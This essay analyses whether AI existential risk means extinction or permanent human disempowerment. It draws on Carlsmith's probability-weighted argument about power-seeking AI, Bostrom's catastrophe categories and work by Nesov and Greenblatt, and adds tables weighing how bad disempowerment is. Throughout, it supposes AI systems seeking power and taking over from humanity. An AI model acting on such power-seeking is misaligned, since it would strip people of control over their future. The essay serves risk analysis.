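- Bangs are sudden disasters that cause extinction.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently stop them from developing into far more capable beings.
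- Shrieks allow that development, but only in a narrow form that realises little of what would have been desirable.
- Whimpers are slow changes through which a far more advanced civilisation loses nearly everything we value.

Badly designed superintelligence appears in two of the groups. In the example under bangs, someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. In the example under shrieks, an AI takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given, but the example doesn't mention everyone dying.

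Bostrom also gave smaller-scale examples of a "terminal" harm, such as death or a lifetime in prison for one person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a people. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not count, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. So the original definition already included the two premises that the restatements add, about permanence and badness.

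In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord also defined existential catastrophe broadly enough to include an unrecoverable dystopia.

### An argument that ends in disempowerment

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses Ord's definition in one of the most detailed versions of the argument. At the time, Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. He gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

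| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable price, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
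| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith said his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

None of the premises of Carlsmith's argument requires anyone to die. He mentions extinction as one way AI systems might disempower people, and adds that they could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. In the September warnings, by contrast, AI systems would take power as a step towards killing everyone.

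The first five premises multiply to 5.4%, so his doubts about the sixth, that disempowerment would be catastrophic, lower the total by only about 0.3 percentage points. He admits he hasn't thought about it very much. Anyone who restates the risk as disempowerment instead of extinction relies heavily on that premise, so it deserves more attention than he gave it.

Others have also treated disempowerment as the central outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that AI will permanently disempower humans from the claim that this would be a catastrophe. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes a leading concern as AI systems acquiring power and permanently disempowering humanity in the process. Judging by its title, his paper criticizes one argument for that concern, so this definition isn't used only by people who are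 worried about AI.

### The warnings that did say extinction

The public has mostly heard the narrower claim. The one-sentence statement of 2023 named extinction, not loss of control, and its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who listed disempowerment with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk, separate from the threat to human existence. The disempowerment he had in mind may have been much milder than an AI takeover, but a reader of the press release could hardly have guessed that "extinction" included losing power.

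In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that this isn't hyperbole.

Whether restating the risk is a retreat therefore depends on what the speaker said before. Carlsmith could warn of disempowerment today without changing his position. If Yudkowsky and Soares warned of disempowerment instead of death, they would be giving up their best-known claim. Judging by their book and website, they haven't. Someone who signed the 2023 statement and now talks only about losing control is making a different claim, even if they believed both all along.

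Shifting the claim from extinction to loss of control can be an honest correction. A person who has read about human resilience might say, "I used to put extinction at 10%, and I now put it at 2%, but I still expect us to lose control." It becomes a motte-and-bailey if they later go back to saying that AI will probably kill your children.

Carlsmith cites several writers who made a broader complaint, that the case for AI risk had "drifted" over the years. He agrees that some of it had, but thinks the main idea stayed the same: very powerful AI systems with the wrong objectives might have reason to disempower people. That is a fair defense of the idea, but the terms have been used less consistently. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that "existential risk" includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, then says he will use it interchangeably with extinction risk, because extinction is his subject.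 Someone who reads the term in a headline doesn't get that explanation, and in ordinary English an existential threat to a country is one that could end the country.

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Levels of Doom*, sees a related danger in using the broader term "existential risk". Someone worried mainly about extinction may use it because they expect everyone to agree that disempowerment is bad too. Not everyone does, so the speaker may lose listeners who would readily have opposed extinction. He therefore thinks it is useful for people who campaign against AI killing everyone to keep talking specifically about extinction. But he also thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments still hold if AI systems care just enough to keep some people alive. If disempowerment is a comparably serious problem, he thinks critics who answer only the extinction claim tend to miss the point.

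### A test for equivocation

A speaker can mislead people without retreating to a weaker claim, by combining the probability of the milder outcome with the stakes of the worse one. The size of a risk depends on how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, and both have to describe the same outcome.

In the example with a 10% chance of takeover, someone who said "there is a 10% chance that AI takes over, so there is a 10% chance that your family dies" would fail the test. The chance that everyone dies is 2.5%, so the speaker has made it four times too high. (Some families would also die in takeovers that left survivors, but the speaker would have to estimate that separately.)

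Readers can make the same mistake with published numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. It presents both figures as evidence that influential people share Hubinger's position. But things could go really badly without human extinction, so Amodei's 25% may be compatible with a very low estimate of extinction. Axios says that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, which is a reason to treat the figures separately.

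Bostrom's 2002 article is easy to misread in the same way. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four of his groups and every cause, including nuclear war and nanotechnology, so it is wrong to quote it as a 25% chance of extinction or of AI killing everyone. People have misread the combined survey question for AI researchers in a similar way.

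Critics can fail the test in reverse, by dismissing the milder outcome because the worse one is improbable. A critic who says "It's absurd to think AI will kill every last person, so we needn't worry about losing control" confuses the two outcomes just as badly.

### "Human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)"

Samuel Marks's phrase from September, which Axios printed, is a harder case. Two days after the warnings, Sebastian Benthall (2026) found something "grimly funny" about the phrase in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* and asked what could be similarly bad to human extinction.

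Benthall, who develops software for modelling interactions among large numbers of agents, breaks risk into three factors:

R = H × E × V

Benthall describes risk in terms of H, the probability of a hazard, E, the value of what is exposed to it (the exposure), and V, how vulnerable that thing is. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Benthall also discusses a BBC interview in which Hinton said that anyone who wanted to know what it was like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Hinton was warning that AI would dominate people, which Benthall calls "a different Exposure".

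Benthall is right, and Hinton's example of chickens helps to show it. Humans dominate chickens but haven't driven them extinct, and chickens far outnumber humans. People's vulnerability to an engineered virus depends on vaccines and on how well communities can isolate themselves, while their vulnerability to domination depends on factors such as whether they could sabotage the AI systems' supply of energy and parts, and who pays to run those systems. Evidence that a virus could kill everyone wouldn't answer these questions about domination, which Benthall would like social scientists to study, partly by looking at how people have dominated one another in the past.

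But Marks's phrase, as he wrote it, does not equivocate. He gives no probability that could have been estimated for a milder outcome, and "similarly bad" covers only outcomes about as bad as extinction. A pleasant life under AI rule would not count for anyone who thinks it much better than death. Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, kept to the same standard at the end of his post, where he wrote of "extinction-level bad outcomes".

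One possible answer to Benthall's question, on Bostrom's account of terminal harms, is the permanent enslavement of the whole species. Another comes from Greenblatt, who says in his notes for Redwood Research that people living under AI rule could suffer fates as bad as death or worse.

The phrase is vague, though. One reader might think of endless torture and another of humanity never settling other galaxies, yet both could agree with Marks's sentence. Neither could tell how much of his worry was about people dying. He could have avoided this by naming one or two of the outcomes and saying whether he thought them more likely than extinction.

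### How bad losing power would be

A number makes it easier to see what depends on this judgement. Let d be how bad it would be to survive without power, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. If d is 0, surviving without power is no loss at all, and if d is 1, it is as bad as everyone dying. With a 10% chance of takeover and extinction in a quarter of takeovers, the total risk is equivalent to this chance of extinction:

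2.5% + 7.5% × d

| d | Equivalent chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 9.25% |
| 1 | 10% |

Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore give estimates of the risk's seriousness that differ almost threefold, if one sets d at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. d could also fall outside the table's range. It is above 1 if AI rule would be worse than extinction. It is negative if people would be better off under AI rule than they are now, and the worlds where they survive then count in favour of taking the risk.

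This fraction differs from Carlsmith's 95%, which is the probability that permanent disempowerment would qualify as an existential catastrophe. Someone could be 95% sure that it qualifies and still think it only half as bad as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against dividing outcomes into existential catastrophes and everything else, which is another reason to ask how bad an outcome is and not only whether it qualifies.

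### Counting the people alive now

People who care mainly about those alive today will often choose a low d. Extinction would kill all of them, while a gentle takeover might leave most with homes, friends and good health. They would lose their say over where civilisation goes, but many feel they have little say already.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives a reason to expect such gentleness. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, and keeping them in better conditions would cost more. A superintelligence would get nothing out of humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. If it cared enough to keep them alive, it could look after them very well with a tiny share of its resources. One reader called this balance very fragile, because people would die out if an AI valued them slightly less, and it would share power with them if it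 valued them slightly more.

But Greenblatt estimates that takeovers that fell short of extinction would still kill about 35% of people on average. Even someone who counted only the deaths of people alive today would then have to set d at about 0.35, making the total risk equivalent to about a 5% chance of extinction. To justify 0.1, they would have to expect far fewer deaths.

Counting only present people can also make delay look harmful. Bostrom observed that if a good future had to include as many people now living as possible, even a smooth transition that came eighty years late would be a disaster, because almost all of them would have died. Similarly, people who hope that AI will cure ageing may see delay as deadly. If they thought AI rulers would provide the cure, they might even choose a negative d.

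Not everyone who focuses on the present puts a low value on what would be lost. Someone who cares about self-government for its own sake could think that a well-fed population had lost most of what mattered if it could not overrule whatever controlled it.

### Counting the long future

People who count everyone who might ever live usually choose a value close to 1. Nesov cites an estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. If AI systems took all but one, humanity would keep about a four-billionth of what it might have had. Extinction would add only the loss of that last galaxy. Measured this way, the two outcomes are almost equally bad, even if the survivors are happy.

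This reasoning assumes that four billion galaxies are worth about four billion times as much as one. Someone who thinks one flourishing galaxy, or even one planet, already achieves most of what matters would choose a much lower d, however far ahead they look. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* objects to the standard definition of existential risk for a related reason. It says the definition covers anything that would ruin the chance of a technological utopia in space, full of digital people. A reader who never wanted that utopia won't see losing it as comparable to dying.

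The AI systems might also do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe, and Carlsmith considers several reasons to hope so. All sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want the same good things, or the AI systems might be conscious and happy, or share some human values. He doubts the first, pointing out that if you build a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win.

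If one of these hopes came true, d would not fall much. The AI systems would hold nearly all the galaxies whether they had killed humanity or spared it, so their happiness would make both outcomes less bad. The ratio between the two would stay about the same, but the risk as a whole would matter less.

Carlsmith also narrows the badness premise. He objects to people losing control before they understand enough to decide whether to give it up. He doesn't assume that humans should rule AI forever, and he thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right. That makes the premise easier to accept, since someone who would welcome AI successors one day can still object to having no say in when they take over or what they are like.

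He discusses a further difficulty with the definition in a footnote. If humanity's potential means the best future still open to it, disempowerment by AI would destroy none of it, because the AI rulers could still bring about a wonderful future if they wanted to. If potential instead means the expected value of the future, disempowerment clearly counts as destroying it, but so might the discovery that the universe is smaller than people thought. He leaves the problem unsolved, as Ord did.

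### Whether the difference should change what people do

Greenblatt's claim that the killing step should rarely affect what people do applies to "typical worldviews". He argues in his notes for Redwood Research that a takeover that spared everyone would still disempower humanity and would probably make the long-run future much less good. This amounts to choosing a high value of d. The table shows how the total risk changes as the probability of the killing step varies between the two figures he mentions, 10% and 90%, with the chance of a takeover still at 10%.

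| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A takeover has a 10% chance of killing everyone | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| A takeover has a 90% chance of killing everyone | 9.1% | 9.9% |

Even this huge disagreement about the killing step barely changes the estimate of the risk for someone with a d of 0.9, so Greenblatt is right about them, but it makes the estimate almost five times larger for someone with a d of 0.1.

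Nesov thinks the distinction can be decisive, and the second kind of person shows how. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence soon would bring benefits large enough to justify a 5% chance of extinction, but no more. With a d of 0.1, a person should go ahead if a takeover has a 10% chance of killing everyone and wait if it has a 90% chance. With a d of 0.9, they should wait in both cases. (In practice, someone with a high d would probably also see less benefit in hurrying, since a few decades hardly matter to the long future.)

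He himself favours waiting. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that if humanity took 1,000 years to prepare for superintelligence, it might keep far more of the universe than AI systems would give it if it hurried. Other disasters could strike during the wait, but people would cause almost all of them, and he thinks a world able to agree on such a long pause could probably prevent those too. That seems too optimistic, because countries might agree not to build one kind of machine and still go to war over territory.

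He accepts that people who put the health and lifespans of those alive today above the rest of the future still have an argument for speed. But he doubts that many seriously hold this view, because so few sign up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. This is weak evidence, because a person can want very much to live longer and still think freezing won't help. One reader told him they had turned cryonics down because they didn't think a revived copy would be them and doubted that anyone would keep the freezers running through a period of upheaval.

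The choice of d also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt mentions that some measures might reduce the number of deaths without preventing an eventual takeover. Suppose researchers could make AI systems slightly kinder, so that only 5% of takeovers killed everyone instead of 25%, while the chance of a takeover stayed at 10%. With a d of 0.1, the risk would fall from 3.25% to 1.45%, a greater reduction than from halving the chance of a takeover. With a d of 0.9, it would fall only from 9.25% to 9.05%, and researchers would do far better to work on preventing the takeover.
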